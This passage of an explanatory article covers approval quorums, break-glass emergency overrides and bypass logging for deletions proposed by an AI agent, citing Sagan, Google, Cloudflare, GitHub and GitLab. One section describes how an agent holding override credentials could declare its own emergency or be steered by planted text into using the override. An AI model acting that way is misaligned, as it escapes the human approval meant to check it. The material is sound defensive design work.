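Requiring all three is a poor rule at 3 a.m. If each answers in time with probability 0.7, all three answer in only 34.3% of cases. The same formula gives the figures for other rules, with "answers" in place of "approves":

| Rule | Calculation | Enough people answer | Failures in 1,000 urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | $0.7^2$ | 49.0% | 510 |
| 2-of-3 | $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3$ | 78.4% | 216 |
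| 2-of-5 | $1 - 0.3^5 - 5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^4$ | 96.9% | 31 |

These failures create the demand for overrides. If Amir or a colleague used break-glass access every time, and all 1,000 deletions went ahead, the override rate would be 21.6% under two-of-three and 3.1% under two-of-five. A short roster alone can produce an override rate of one in five, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest, so a company should work out the override rate to expect from its roster before it blames its engineers.

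A longer roster can't eliminate the demand for overrides. Suppose the paging service is down during one urgent request in 20, and each approver's 0.7 chance of responding applies only when it works. Under a two-of-five quorum, failures rise from 31 to 79 per 1,000 urgent requests, and 50 of those would remain even with a hundred names on the roster.

### Compromised accounts

Every name on the roster is also one more account to steal. With a 1% chance per account, the chance that an attacker controls at least two of three is

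$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 = 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. For a roster of five it is 0.10%. The risk roughly triples, but it stays far below the 1% for a gate that depends on one account.

This comparison overstates the quorum's benefit, because the 0.03% above holds only if honest approvers reliably refuse dangerous requests. If they don't, an attacker with one account may not need to steal another. Suppose the attacker controls Amir's account and uses it to approve the deletion. Beth and Chen are honest, but each approves a dangerous request 86.4% of the time, so without a veto at least one of them supplies the missing approval in 98% of cases. The chance that a roster of three contains at least one compromised account is 3.0%, so the attacker's overall chance of getting a deletion through is about 2.9%, nearly a hundred times the earlier figure.

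Shared infrastructure can also matter more than the number of approvers. If there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker controls the administrator who can reset everyone's login, that is over three times the chance of two out of three separate accounts being stolen. Approvers may also be attackers themselves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That share can't be converted into a probability per guard or per approver, but it is a reason to vet new approvers before adding them.

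If each person has a veto, an attacker can block a deletion with a single compromised account. The chance that at least one account is compromised is 3.0% with three people and 4.9% with five.

### Sagan's case against redundancy

All of this assumes that people work the same way however many colleagues they have. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that this is a simplification. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear security at Stanford University, disputed the assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less secure.

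The first is common causes, where an added component may bring down the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example about aircraft engines. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy all the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and the plane can fly on any one engine. Then a single-engine plane crashes on 0.10% of flights, a twin on 0.08% and a three-engine plane on 0.12%. The third engine causes more crashes through these destructive failures than it prevents by providing backup power. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

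If a rule requires two approvers, one bad approver can't cause a deletion alone, whereas a single engine can catch fire by itself. The engine example better fits the people who administer the gate, because each extra administrator who can edit the roster alone is another person who could compromise the gate without help.

Sagan's next reason is shirking, where people put in less effort because they believe others will make up for it. Backup engine parts don't have this problem, but Beth may review less carefully because she knows that Amir has already looked. Two reviewers are worse than one if shirking cuts each person's catch rate from 13.6% to below 7.0%, since $1 - (1-0.070)^2$ is about 0.136. A later section covers experiments on whether approvers shirk that much.

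Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* how much the result depends on the numbers chosen. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together reach 84%, but five reach only 56% and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The group's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of plausible size. No public data showed which curve was right, but Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't find that guards become useless after the first few.

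Sagan also argued that people take more risk when they feel protected, and he interpreted the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported a delay because cold might stiffen a rubber seal. They changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold disabled both. Other accounts of the decision stress pressure to launch, or engineering rules that had come to treat known risks as acceptable, so the case does not settle the matter. In the database example, the company might let the agent propose riskier deletions because two people check them. Adding a second independent reviewer cuts the dangerous deletions that get through by 13.6%, and a 16% rise in dangerous requests would be enough to cancel that.

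Norman (2004) argued in *With safety and security, more can be less* that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, which bears directly on overrides. He also suspected that shirking played a part in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, because more than 100 reviewers had missed its apparently upside-down switches. One crash isn't enough to show that fewer reviewers would have done better.

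Several replies accepted Sagan's mechanisms but questioned how much they matter. Bunn pointed out that a larger force can make a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. He also thought that hurried expansion causes other problems, such as overtired staff and weaker background checks. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and separated failures that spread between components from failures with a shared outside cause. The distinction is useful for approvers because the remedies differ. If Beth approves because Amir did, the gate can hide his answer until she has given hers. If both trust the same faulty dashboard, hiding his answer doesn't help, and Beth needs another source of information.

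Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a guard force. Common causes made security fall as the force grew, mainly because the number of infiltrators rose while the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed. Shirking made this worse. Extra risk-taking did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common cause. Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses because field data were lacking, so it tests whether the argument is consistent but can't measure how strong the effects are. Sagan said at a 2017 panel, transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had made them both see how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

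### Choosing the rule for the database

The company can choose its rule for deletions in this order.

1. **Decide whether to gate the deletion at all.** Estimate $\beta$ for this class of action. Deleting a temporary file probably falls below the level where a gate pays. Deleting what may be the only sound backup is well above it.
2. **Set $k$ at two.** One stolen account or one careless click is then not enough. Three approvals would catch more, but a roster of three would fail to supply them in two urgent cases out of three.
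3. **Add a veto.** Without one, two-of-three catches less than Amir alone. The veto should survive resubmission, and the gate should treat a refusal differently from silence: no answer may justify an override, whereas "no" is a reason to stop.
4. **Lengthen the roster until reviewers can keep up with the overrides.** If the company has 50 urgent deletions a year, two-of-three leaves about 11 without a quorum, two-of-four about four, and two-of-five between one and two. Each new name should belong to someone who understands the database. If only one more person does, stop at four.
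5. **Look for shared points of failure.** Check whether the approvers depend on one paging service, one administrator or one dashboard. Fixing one of these may do more good than adding a person.
6. **Replace the assumptions with measurements.** Pager logs show how often each person answers in time. Harmless test requests that look dangerous show how often people refuse, and sending the same test to two people separately shows how far their mistakes coincide.

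On the figures used here, the company would add two qualified engineers as approvers and adopt two-of-five with a veto, allowing the action as soon as the second approval arrives. Compared with two-of-three under the same veto, this raises the chance of two stolen accounts from 0.03% to 0.10% and cuts failed urgent requests from 216 to 31 in 1,000. If the tests in step 6 show that people refuse only one dangerous request in seven, the company should work next on what approvers see and how many requests they get, because requiring a third approver would still catch only 35.5% of dangerous requests.

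## How emergency access is built

Even with a roster of five, two approvals will sometimes not arrive in time. An emergency route has to cover these cases, as well as nights when everyone is awake but the approval system is down. If only the approvers are missing, the gate can still check who Amir is, limit what he may do and record what he does. If the gate or the login system has failed, separate equipment has to do all three.

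### The stages of an override

Suppose the agent asks at 3:00 to delete copy A. Amir approves at 3:04, but Beth and Chen each miss two calls. By 3:15 the disk is 97% full, and Amir starts an override.

1. At 3:15 Amir declares the emergency. He enters the incident number, says what will happen if nobody acts, and notes that Beth and Chen have not answered.
2. At 3:16 he authenticates again, using a small hardware key that he has to touch. A stolen password is no longer enough.
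3. At 3:17 the system gives him limited powers. For 30 minutes he may move or delete backup copies on this one server. He can't change permissions, edit the log or alter the live database.
4. The system alerts Beth, Chen, a duty manager and the security team before Amir can use these powers. Any of them can stop him.
5. At 3:20 he acts under recording. Every command and its result go to a log on another machine.
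6. At 3:47 his powers expire, whether or not he remembers to give them up.
7. In the morning the system hands the record to Beth and a manager for review.

The order matters most at the fourth stage, because people who are alerted after the deletion can no longer prevent it. The location of the log matters too, because a log on the full disk would stop recording just when Amir needs it.

A typed explanation is weak evidence of an emergency, since Amir can type anything. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends linking access to a bug, ticket or incident number that a program can check. The program can confirm that the incident exists and concerns this server.

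Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, go further in a design for medical records. A doctor's emergency request contains biometric proof of the patient's identity and measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen, instead of naming a record. The system infers the patient's condition from the measurements and decides which records are relevant. In simulations with synthetic data, this withheld most of the irrelevant material and released what was clinically essential. The database company could similarly require a disk reading from its monitoring system and limit Amir's powers to that disk. But the agent can write to the disk, so it could cause the emergency by filling the disk, and an accurate reading wouldn't show that the emergency was genuine.

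The powers Amir receives also determine how useful the recording will be. If he can run only a few specific commands, the log shows exactly what he did. Barrett and colleagues warn that in an open session, where the user can type any command, a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many logging tools, and even a full transcript may be hard to follow. For emergencies that need commands nobody foresaw, they suggest sending the session through a closely monitored machine that connects only to the relevant servers, has no internet access and may require a colleague to approve each command.

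### Early designs

The idea of granting access first and judging it later is older than most break-glass systems. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. His example is an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline. Someone has changed the printer's configuration, and the only person allowed to fix it cannot be found.

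Povey divided actions into legitimate, dangerous, and questionable. The system explicitly allows legitimate actions and forbids dangerous ones. Questionable actions may be reasonable but need privileges the user doesn't normally have, like the employee's repair of the printer. Under his "optimistic" access control, the system grants questionable requests, and an administrator later reverses any that were inappropriate.

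Povey's approach to emergency access only works if the administrator can reverse users' actions. He therefore required every permitted procedure to come with a compensating one that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also write enough information to an append-only log to carry out the reversal. He built a prototype for a version of Unix, which logged users' actions and could undo their changes to files. He thought the approach might suit time-critical, collaborative work such as health care, but not accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit.

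Povey's rules would not let Amir permanently delete copy A, because a permanent deletion has no compensating procedure. They would let him move it to another machine, because he or someone else could move it back. Moving it would solve the problem if the company has spare storage. Requiring actions to be reversible is a good default for any override, but it helps less when the harm comes from reading something. An administrator can restore a changed medical record, but can't make a colleague who read it forget what it contained.

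In 2004, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee addressed a different problem, which is what to do when the normal login itself fails. As Brucker and Petritsch summarise the approach, an organisation creates emergency accounts in advance, so it can decide their permissions calmly. It then distributes the login details, for example on a printed page, smart card or token, monitors any use of the accounts, and cleans up afterwards. The database company might keep the details in a sealed envelope in a safe. Cleaning up would include changing the password, because Amir would have seen it.

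The 2004 paper therefore added a route that works without the normal login. The drawback is that this route needs a permanent, powerful account, which someone can steal. If several people share the account, the company also needs a separate record of who opened the envelope.

Brucker and Petritsch wanted to avoid these accounts by making the override part of the normal access rules. They start by comparing how strict two policies are. Policy $p$ is at least as strict as policy $p'$, written $p \sqsubseteq p'$, if $p'$ allows every sequence of actions that $p$ allows. If $p_{reg}$ is the regular policy, the emergency levels are the policies that allow everything it allows and something more:

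$$L = \{\,p : p_{reg} \sqsubseteq p \text{ and } p \neq p_{reg}\,\}$$

Each level is either active or inactive, and a separate policy specifies who may activate it. A request is an override if the regular policy denies it but at least one active level allows it.

For the database, a lower level of emergency access might let the on-call engineer move backup copies, and a higher one might also let him delete them. When both are active, the system checks the regular policy first, then the lower level, then the higher one, and stops at the first that allows the request. If Amir asks to move copy A, he gets permission under the lower level, so the system doesn't check the higher one. A request that the regular policy allows never counts as an override, even during an emergency.

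A level can also impose obligations, such as detailed logging or a confirmation from the user. Before Amir confirms, he should see what the regular policy forbids, why it forbids it, and what could go wrong. Brucker and Petritsch would drop the confirmation for some levels, for instance in a crisis-management system during a major disaster.

If the software can't fulfil every obligation, it must refuse the request. This stops Amir from acting without a record, but it also lets a broken log block the override. The design depends on working software to evaluate the policies and enforce the result, so it can't fully replace the envelope in the safe. The company needs an emergency level for nights when Beth and Chen don't answer, and an emergency account for nights when the login or the gate is down.

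### How Google handles emergencies

Google's published documents describe several emergency routes with different rules. Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, explain how their own team decides which to use. Both are site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running. Their team prefers automation, then tools that guide a person through a change, then a manual command that a colleague has approved. Break-glass access comes last, and an engineer may use it only if all of the following are true:

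- An incident needs an immediate change.
- The usual tools can't make the change or aren't working.
- The system for getting a colleague's approval isn't working either.
- The engineer is someone who should have access to the thing that needs changing.

Amir's case would not meet the third condition, because the company's approval system works but the approvers are unavailable. A large company can avoid this problem by having more people on call.

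Google (2024) describes stricter rules for its most sensitive systems. Engineers hold powerful permissions only temporarily. To get them, an eligible engineer requests membership of a role, gives a business reason, and obtains approval from another authorised person. The membership typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. Nobody can access the most security-critical services alone, even in an emergency.

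Google lets one person open a command session on a machine without approval in only one case, when staff are locked out of its systems. Google creates the keys for these sessions in a separate, auditable process, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs a complete transcript of each session.

Google runs programs across its machines with a system called Borg. A check called Binary Authorization for Borg stops programs from starting unless their code and configuration meet the service's policy, which usually means a colleague has reviewed them. In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check with a special flag and a written justification. The procedure doesn't mention a second approver. Developers can also use the flag to release software if the check itself breaks.

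| Emergency route | Who can use it | Second person | What stays in force | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary membership of a sensitive role | People eligible for the role | Required | Time limit and live monitoring | The approver; for the most critical services, a security team audits every grant |
| Command session in a lockout | Whoever can get the offline keys | Not required | Full recording of the session | Anyone who reads the transcript |
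| Emergency release on Borg | The developer releasing the program | None mentioned | Checks at least once a day after release | The central security team and the team that owns the service |
| Break-glass access on Beekley and Bird's team | An engineer who should have access to the system | Not required, because approval is unavailable | Logging and monitoring | An auditing team, which asks for the reason |

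The emergency release does not expire automatically. The daily checks find programs that started under the flag and notify the team that owns the service, but that team has to fix the problem. If it doesn't, unreviewed code could keep running after the emergency. The log points to a snapshot of the code, so reviewers can see exactly what ran.

All of this comes from Google's own descriptions, and the written ones were last updated in mid-2024. Google calls temporary access to its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no number, so outsiders can't calculate an override rate.

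### Whether an override needs two people

The reason to require a second person for the override is that an attacker will choose the easiest way in. If Amir, Beth and Chen can each use the override alone, an attacker needs only one of their accounts, even though the normal route requires two approvals. Requiring a separate hardware key makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a malicious engineer who already has the key.

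The size of this loss depends on how carefully people review. As the last section showed, when no one has a veto, careless approvers already let most attackers who control one account through the normal gate, so a one-person override would make things only slightly worse. The rule protects the company more when approvers are careful, so the override then has to be as hard to abuse as the normal gate.

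The case against requiring a second person to confirm the override is that Amir needs the override because he couldn't find a second person. If Beth or Chen had to confirm it, a failed paging service would block both the normal approval and the override.

Someone outside the roster could confirm the override instead. An approver has to understand whether copy A is safe to delete, but the person confirming an override only needs to check that there is an incident, that the request really came from Amir, and that the normal approvers aren't answering. A duty manager in another time zone could do this. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that two-person approval for broad access can work as a break-glass mechanism for unusual actions that have no set procedure. Confirmation needn't be slow, since Beekley and Bird say that a colleague's approval takes about a minute in a typical incident when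 the system is working.

A duty manager may still agree too easily. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may be reluctant to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. A filling disk at 3 a.m. adds pressure. The duty manager is therefore more likely to catch a stolen account, by ringing Amir on a known number, than Amir's own mistakes.

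A compromise is to let Amir start alone but require someone else to confirm within, say, ten minutes. If nobody does, his emergency access ends. This lets him respond immediately and limits how long an attacker can work unnoticed. But deleting a backup takes seconds, so an attacker could finish long before the ten minutes are up.

Povey's requirement that actions be reversible helps here. In the first ten minutes Amir could pause the agent, stop unimportant programs from writing to the disk, or move copy A elsewhere. He could delete copy A only after someone else had confirmed. Suppose two duty managers can confirm, and each independently answers in time with probability 0.7. At least one then answers in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, Amir could do nothing if the override needed two people from the start, but under the compromise he can still take the reversible steps to delay the problem.

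If Amir can start another override when the first lapses, an attacker with his key could do the same and keep the powers indefinitely. A lapse should therefore block further one-person overrides on that server until someone has reviewed the first. If the duty manager refuses the override, the powers should end at once, because the manager may have learned that Amir is asleep and someone else is using his key.

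The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the reversible steps aren't enough and nobody confirms. It should probably accept the downtime when a copy may be the only sound backup, but the choice may be different for systems where waiting could lead to deaths.

If the confirmation system is down, emergency powers that need confirmation would lapse during the outage they were meant for. This is the best argument for a narrow exception like Google's lockout keys, which one person can use, but only after fetching them from offline storage.

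### A route that works during an outage

Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, found this kind of dependence in its systems after global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. It controls access to its infrastructure with its own security products, which run on its own network. If a network-wide outage disabled those products, engineers could lose the access they needed to repair it. Cloudflare had break-glass routes, but only "a handful of people" could use them, and the routes reached a limited set of tools.

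The company reviewed the tools its engineers need to see what is happening, find faults and make changes. It then built backup authorization routes for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies (programs that pass on requests). After exercises with small teams, it held a drill for the whole engineering organisation on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 participants.

The database company can look for similar dependencies by following each stage of Amir's override. He can't declare an emergency if the incident system runs on the failed server. If the normal login service is down, he can't use a hardware key that works only with that service or fetch an emergency password from a password manager that requires it. The alert may depend on the paging service that failed to reach Beth and Chen. Removing all shared parts would be expensive, but the company should at least know which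 ones would stop the override if they failed.

Barrett and colleagues describe using physical location as an alternative to the normal checks. Google's everyday system gives nobody extra access for being inside a company building, but Google's engineers recommend that the emergency route work only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security. The room's security then partly replaces the failed login system. This may suit a company whose offices are always staffed, but it wouldn't help Amir if he is at home.

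Practice matters because people forget procedures they rarely use, and changes to other systems can break an emergency route unnoticed. Beekley and Bird's team uses its break-glass process periodically for this reason, and Cloudflare runs drills and has automation that keeps the routes working. The database company could switch off the normal login in a test environment every few months and ask Amir, Beth and Chen to complete an override there.

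Cloudflare reports how many people joined its drill, but not how long they took, how many failed or whether anyone has needed the emergency access routes since. The drill gave many engineers practice, but it doesn't show that the routes would work in a real outage, which might disable something the exercise left running.

Cloudflare also made its emergency routes available to more people, while Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping break-glass access highly restricted, usually to the SRE team. Both positions are reasonable. If only five people have access, they may all be asleep or cut off. But at the 1% risk per account assumed earlier, the chance that at least one account is compromised rises from 4.9% with five people to 87% with 200. These figures illustrate the trade-off rather than measure Cloudflare's risk. They assume that one account is enough to get in, and Cloudflare doesn't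 say that it is, or that everyone in the drill has permanent access.

Wider access and regular practice could also make overrides routine, because more people know how to skip the wait for approval. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become an everyday occurrence if nobody takes the audits seriously. (The next section covers records and reviews.)

A company can reduce this risk while still giving many people access. It can keep the backup route closed until independent monitoring shows that the normal one has failed, though a fault in the monitoring could then lock everyone out. It can also limit each person to the systems they look after. Improving the ordinary tools makes emergency access less tempting. Beekley and Bird say that after their team began enforcing its order of preference, it made half as many manual, colleague-approved changes as in the previous year. That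 figure doesn't count break-glass use, but it suggests that many manual changes weren't necessary.

### Keeping override credentials from agents

An agent that can use the override isn't really gated, because it can decide for itself that the situation is an emergency. It may be wrong, as in the earlier example where an agent mistook the only usable backups for unfinished ones. An attacker could also plant text in a web page or log file that tells the agent there is an emergency and it should use its override. And an agent can use the override many times before anyone reads the first alert.

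The *Sovereign Execution Broker* design, by He and Yu, who also proposed the quorum of AI reviewers, keeps all powerful credentials away from agents. The agent can only propose a change. A separate program, the broker, checks that the proposal has a valid, unrevoked certificate of approval, that the request matches the certificate, and that the system hasn't changed too much since the approval. The broker then obtains a short-lived credential for that one change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon allows.

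He and Yu argue that under this design an agent can't change a live system without a valid certificate. Their proof assumes that agents hold no credentials of their own for changing live systems and share none with the people who handle emergencies. An agent with an override credential could make a change without a certificate, so the proof would no longer hold.

In the prototype, the broker refuses all requests if it has been unable for five seconds to check for revoked approvals. The agent can't bypass this, but an authorised operator can sign an emergency request. The broker carries it out if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy allows the action. A valid signature alone isn't enough because He and Yu assume that some operators might misuse this route.

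The prototype blocked every unauthorised change in tests covering nine kinds of fault and attack, with 1,000 cases of each. None of the tests involved a human override, so they don't show whether the emergency policy would stop a dishonest operator.

The human override also needs a working broker, so an outage would stop Amir's signed request. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker is a single point of failure, because agents can't change anything while it is down. For outages, the company needs an emergency account that the cloud provider accepts directly. That account bypasses all the broker's checks, so its credentials should be stored offline, like Google's lockout keys.

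Leaving the agent off the list of people who may use the override isn't enough, because many agents run on an engineer's own computer and can read its files or use its open sessions. If Amir stores the override key as a file on his laptop, his agent may be able to use it. A hardware key that he has to touch is safer. Beekley and Bird mention a test that their team couldn't automate because someone had to press a physical button. An override needs this kind of physical step, even though it was inconvenient for their team.

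Malicious software could still show Amir a harmless request on his laptop and have him authorise a different one. Barrett and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the user reads and approves the request on a secured phone, so an attacker would have to compromise both the phone and the laptop. The phone doesn't protect against Amir himself, so it can't replace a second person.

In an emergency, the agent can still call the approvers, collect disk readings and draft the request. Amir should check the important facts elsewhere, especially whether copy A is the only sound backup, because the agent's draft may repeat the mistake that led to its proposal. He also shouldn't hand the agent his emergency session to finish the job. Signing one specific action and letting the broker carry it out is safer.

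When the override begins, the company should also cancel any approvals the agent has not yet used. Otherwise the agent might delete copy B under an earlier approval while Amir is moving copy A. The broker built by He and Yu can do this by raising a counter, which invalidates all earlier certificates. In their tests, the broker was rejecting every old certificate within 5.2 seconds.

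## Keeping an override from counting as an approval

At 3:20 Amir used the override to delete copy A, and at 3:47 his powers expired. One person authorised a deletion that normally needs two people's approval. If the log records it as "approved", someone who reads the log next month can't tell it from a deletion that Amir and Beth both checked.

### What the record should show

A request that reaches the gate ends in one of four states, and only one of them leads anywhere else:

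```
            +--> approved
            |
            +--> refused
requested --+
            +--> expired
            |
            +--> overridden --> reviewed
```

"Approved" means the quorum agreed in time, "refused" means someone vetoed the request, and "expired" means time ran out. "Overridden" means the action went ahead through the break-glass route. A review afterwards changes "overridden" to "reviewed", but neither status can change to "approved".

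Approvers decide while they can still stop the action. Beth reviews the deletion the next morning, when she can no longer stop it and already knows how it turned out. If a favourable review turned an override into an approval, the override rate would also fall as reviewers worked through their backlog, and could reach zero by the time they finished. Marking an override as reviewed shouldn't imply that it was justified, so the reviewers' finding needs its own field.

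The gate also needs a rule for late votes. Suppose Beth wakes up and approves at 3:18. That is within 15 minutes of Amir's approval at 3:04, and he hasn't deleted anything yet. There is now a quorum, so the deletion can go ahead as approved and the override should close unused. If she approves at 3:25, copy A has already been gone for five minutes. The software should then keep her vote as a comment on an overridden action, because a program that only counts votes would relabel the deletion as approved.

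A report that counts only completed actions hides all of this. Here are two invented quarters at the database company:

| Deletion requests | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 38 | 10 |
| Overridden | 2 | 30 |
| Refused | 4 | 0 |
| Expired | 3 | 0 |
| Completed (approved or overridden) | 40 | 40 |

The report shows 40 deletions in each quarter, but the override rate has risen from 5% to 75%. The lack of refusals is also a warning, because when no requests are refused or expire, engineers have probably stopped waiting for answers.

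Giving overrides their own record type prevents this confusion but takes some programming, because every program that acts on "approved" must also handle "overridden". The distinction has little practical effect if a later report merges the two under a heading such as "authorised". It can also be missing from the original record. The format for recording attempted changes in He and Yu's *Sovereign Execution Broker* has no field for whether a certificate or an override authorised the change, so a company using this format would have to add one.

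Override records can be wrong, and they should be corrected by adding a note rather than deleting the entry, because administrators who could delete mistaken entries could also delete embarrassing ones. For several days in January 2023, a bug made GitHub log overrides that had not happened. GitHub's *False-alert flags will appear in audit logs due to a bug* (2023) explains that the company doesn't delete security log events, even mistaken ones, so it marked these as false alerts.

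### How GitHub and GitLab log a bypass

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, GitHub records a separate event when an administrator overrides a branch protection rule, such as required review. The event includes the person, the time, the branch, a field for reasons and codes for what the administrator overrode. Other events record changes to the number of required approvals and to the list of people who may bypass the rules.

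GitHub also has a results page that marks each action as a pass, a fail or a bypass, as its *Managing rulesets for a repository* explains. A dashboard totals these results for one repository or a whole organisation and shows who bypasses the rules most often. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) announced its full release in August. To estimate its override rate, a company can filter the results to the rules that require approval, then divide bypasses by the total of passes and bypasses. It should leave out fails because those actions didn't go ahead.

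The calculation misses anyone with an exemption. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes the standard bypass as a "break glass" action with prominent audit signals, whereas the new exemption "silently skips enforcement". According to GitHub's *Setting ruleset bypasses for repository migrations*, GitHub evaluates the rules for a standard bypass and asks the user whether to bypass them, but does neither for an exemption. An exempt action therefore presumably shows up as neither a pass nor a bypass.

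GitHub recommends exemptions for trusted, high-volume automation, where a prompt would serve no purpose. But administrators can also exempt people through their roles and teams. They can grant the same exemptions from push protection, GitHub's check that stops users from uploading passwords and keys. When an exempt user uploads a password or key, GitHub skips the check and creates no bypass request, according to GitHub's *Push protection exemptions for roles, teams, and apps* (2026).

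An exemption is an open decision when someone grants it, but it can later become silent substitution. For example, a company might exempt its database agent so that it can delete temporary files, and the agent might later use the exemption to delete backups.

GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* let a company name users, groups or roles who may skip required approvals in urgent situations. They have to give a reason, and GitLab logs each bypass as an audit event in the separate project that holds the security policies. An earlier design proposal, *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* (sashi_kumar, 2025), gave these bypasses their own database table, with the user, policy, branches and reason. It also gave each approval rule a separate "bypassed" marker, so a bypassed rule would not look like a satisfied one.

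Neither GitHub's event nor the proposed GitLab table has a field for the result of a later review. A company that wants the "reviewed" state has to store it elsewhere and link it to the event.

Users can also avoid the override log by changing the approval rule. In GitLab's *MR approval change audit event*, a user reported that lowering the number of approvers in a project's settings created an audit event, but lowering it inside a single merge request did not. The user wanted to know when developers did this "to sidestep approval rules". If Amir can change two-of-three to one-of-three for one deletion, he doesn't need an override, and the deletion is logged as approved. The gate should record every change to the quorum or roster, and treat a change for one request as an override.

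GitLab's warn mode can have a similar effect. It lets a company try out a policy before enforcing it, and during the trial users can dismiss a violation by giving a reason. GitLab logs these bypasses, but the approval rule stays optional until someone ends the trial.

Some audit logs record nothing until someone turns them on. Microsoft's Azure DevOps can log bypasses of review rules, but the *Sprint 202 update* made auditing optional, and organisations that weren't already using it had to switch it on. A company should test that bypasses are logged by making a harmless one and looking for the record.

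### Notice and expiry

A log can't replace the alert that Beth and Chen get before Amir acts. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, the audit log covers 180 days and only the organisation's owners can open it. An engineer whose review was bypassed may therefore be unable to see the record, so the company has to send a separate notice. It also has to export the log if it wants to compare one year with the next.

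Sending a notice as soon as someone uses an override ensures that other people are told about it. But the notices interrupt people, sometimes at night, and people who get too many stop reading them. Security teams often respond by filtering out notices about familiar names, which can hide the overrides the notices were meant to reveal.

KQL Search's *GitHub Pull Request Policy Bypassing*, a published search query for security teams, looks for people who have overridden a GitHub rule in the past two days. It excludes anyone on a fixed list of authorised users and anyone who also overrode a rule between two and 14 days ago. If Amir starts using the override once a week, the query flags only his first use, because each later one comes seven days after another. The query is a reasonable way to look for a stolen account that has never bypassed a rule before, but it is a poor check on overuse because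 it leaves out the most frequent users. The company needs a second alarm that counts repeated use.

Automatic expiry stops emergency powers from outlasting the emergency, but Amir may have to renew them halfway through a long repair. If a script renews them for him, expiry no longer limits them. The log should record each renewal as a further override.

Exemptions usually also need an end date and a named person who has to justify keeping them. GitHub says that leaving its exemption for repository migrations in place afterwards poses no security risk, because it applies only to GitHub's own migration service and ordinary users can't reach it. An exemption for Amir, or for an agent that takes instructions from many people, isn't limited in this way.

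### The after-the-fact review

The reviewers must not have taken part in the override. That rules out Amir, any duty manager who confirmed the emergency, and Dana, whose instruction led to the request. Beth knows enough to judge the deletion, but the review also covers why she missed two calls. She can review the technical decision while a manager from another team looks at the failure to reach her.

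They should answer five questions, each from evidence that Amir didn't write himself:

1. **Was there an emergency?** Readings from the monitoring system show how fast the disk was filling.
2. **Had normal approval failed?** The paging log shows whom the system called, when, and whether anyone refused.
3. **Did Amir do only what the emergency required?** The reviewers compare his recorded commands with the purpose he declared.
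4. **Could he have done something reversible?** If another machine had space for copy A, he should have moved it.
5. **What would make the next override unnecessary?** The answer needs an owner and a date.

The reviewers should judge Amir by what he could have known at 3:20, not by whether copy A turned out to be a spare or the only sound backup. Knowing the outcome can make a reckless deletion look sensible or a careful one look reckless.

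Reviewing overrides catches those that looked urgent but weren't, and discourages people from inventing emergencies. If two reviewers spend an hour each on every override, the two in the table's first quarter take four hours and the 30 in its second quarter take 60. With that much to review, reviewers will be tempted to mark everything "justified", especially if Beth expects Amir to review her override next month. The company could test whether reviewers are really checking by having a different team repeat a few reviews without seeing the original findings. If reviewers find nothing wrong and recommend no changes in 60 reviews in a row, they may not be checking, and the company should look at how long each review took.

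A review deadline keeps overrides from piling up only if missing it has a consequence. The company could allow three working days for the review. If the review is late, an engineer who wants another override for the same class of action would need a duty manager to confirm it before he starts, instead of starting alone and getting confirmation within ten minutes. Closing the emergency route entirely would be too harsh, because the next emergency may be real. Punishing Amir for a late review would be unfair, since he can't make the reviewers hurry. The company should raise the missed deadline with the manager responsible for the reviewers.

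Deadlines make reviewers work at inconvenient moments and can produce a burst of one-word reviews on the third afternoon. The system should therefore accept a review only if it answers each of the five questions and gives evidence for each answer. This makes careless reviews easier to spot, though it won't guarantee careful work.

### Limits and alarms

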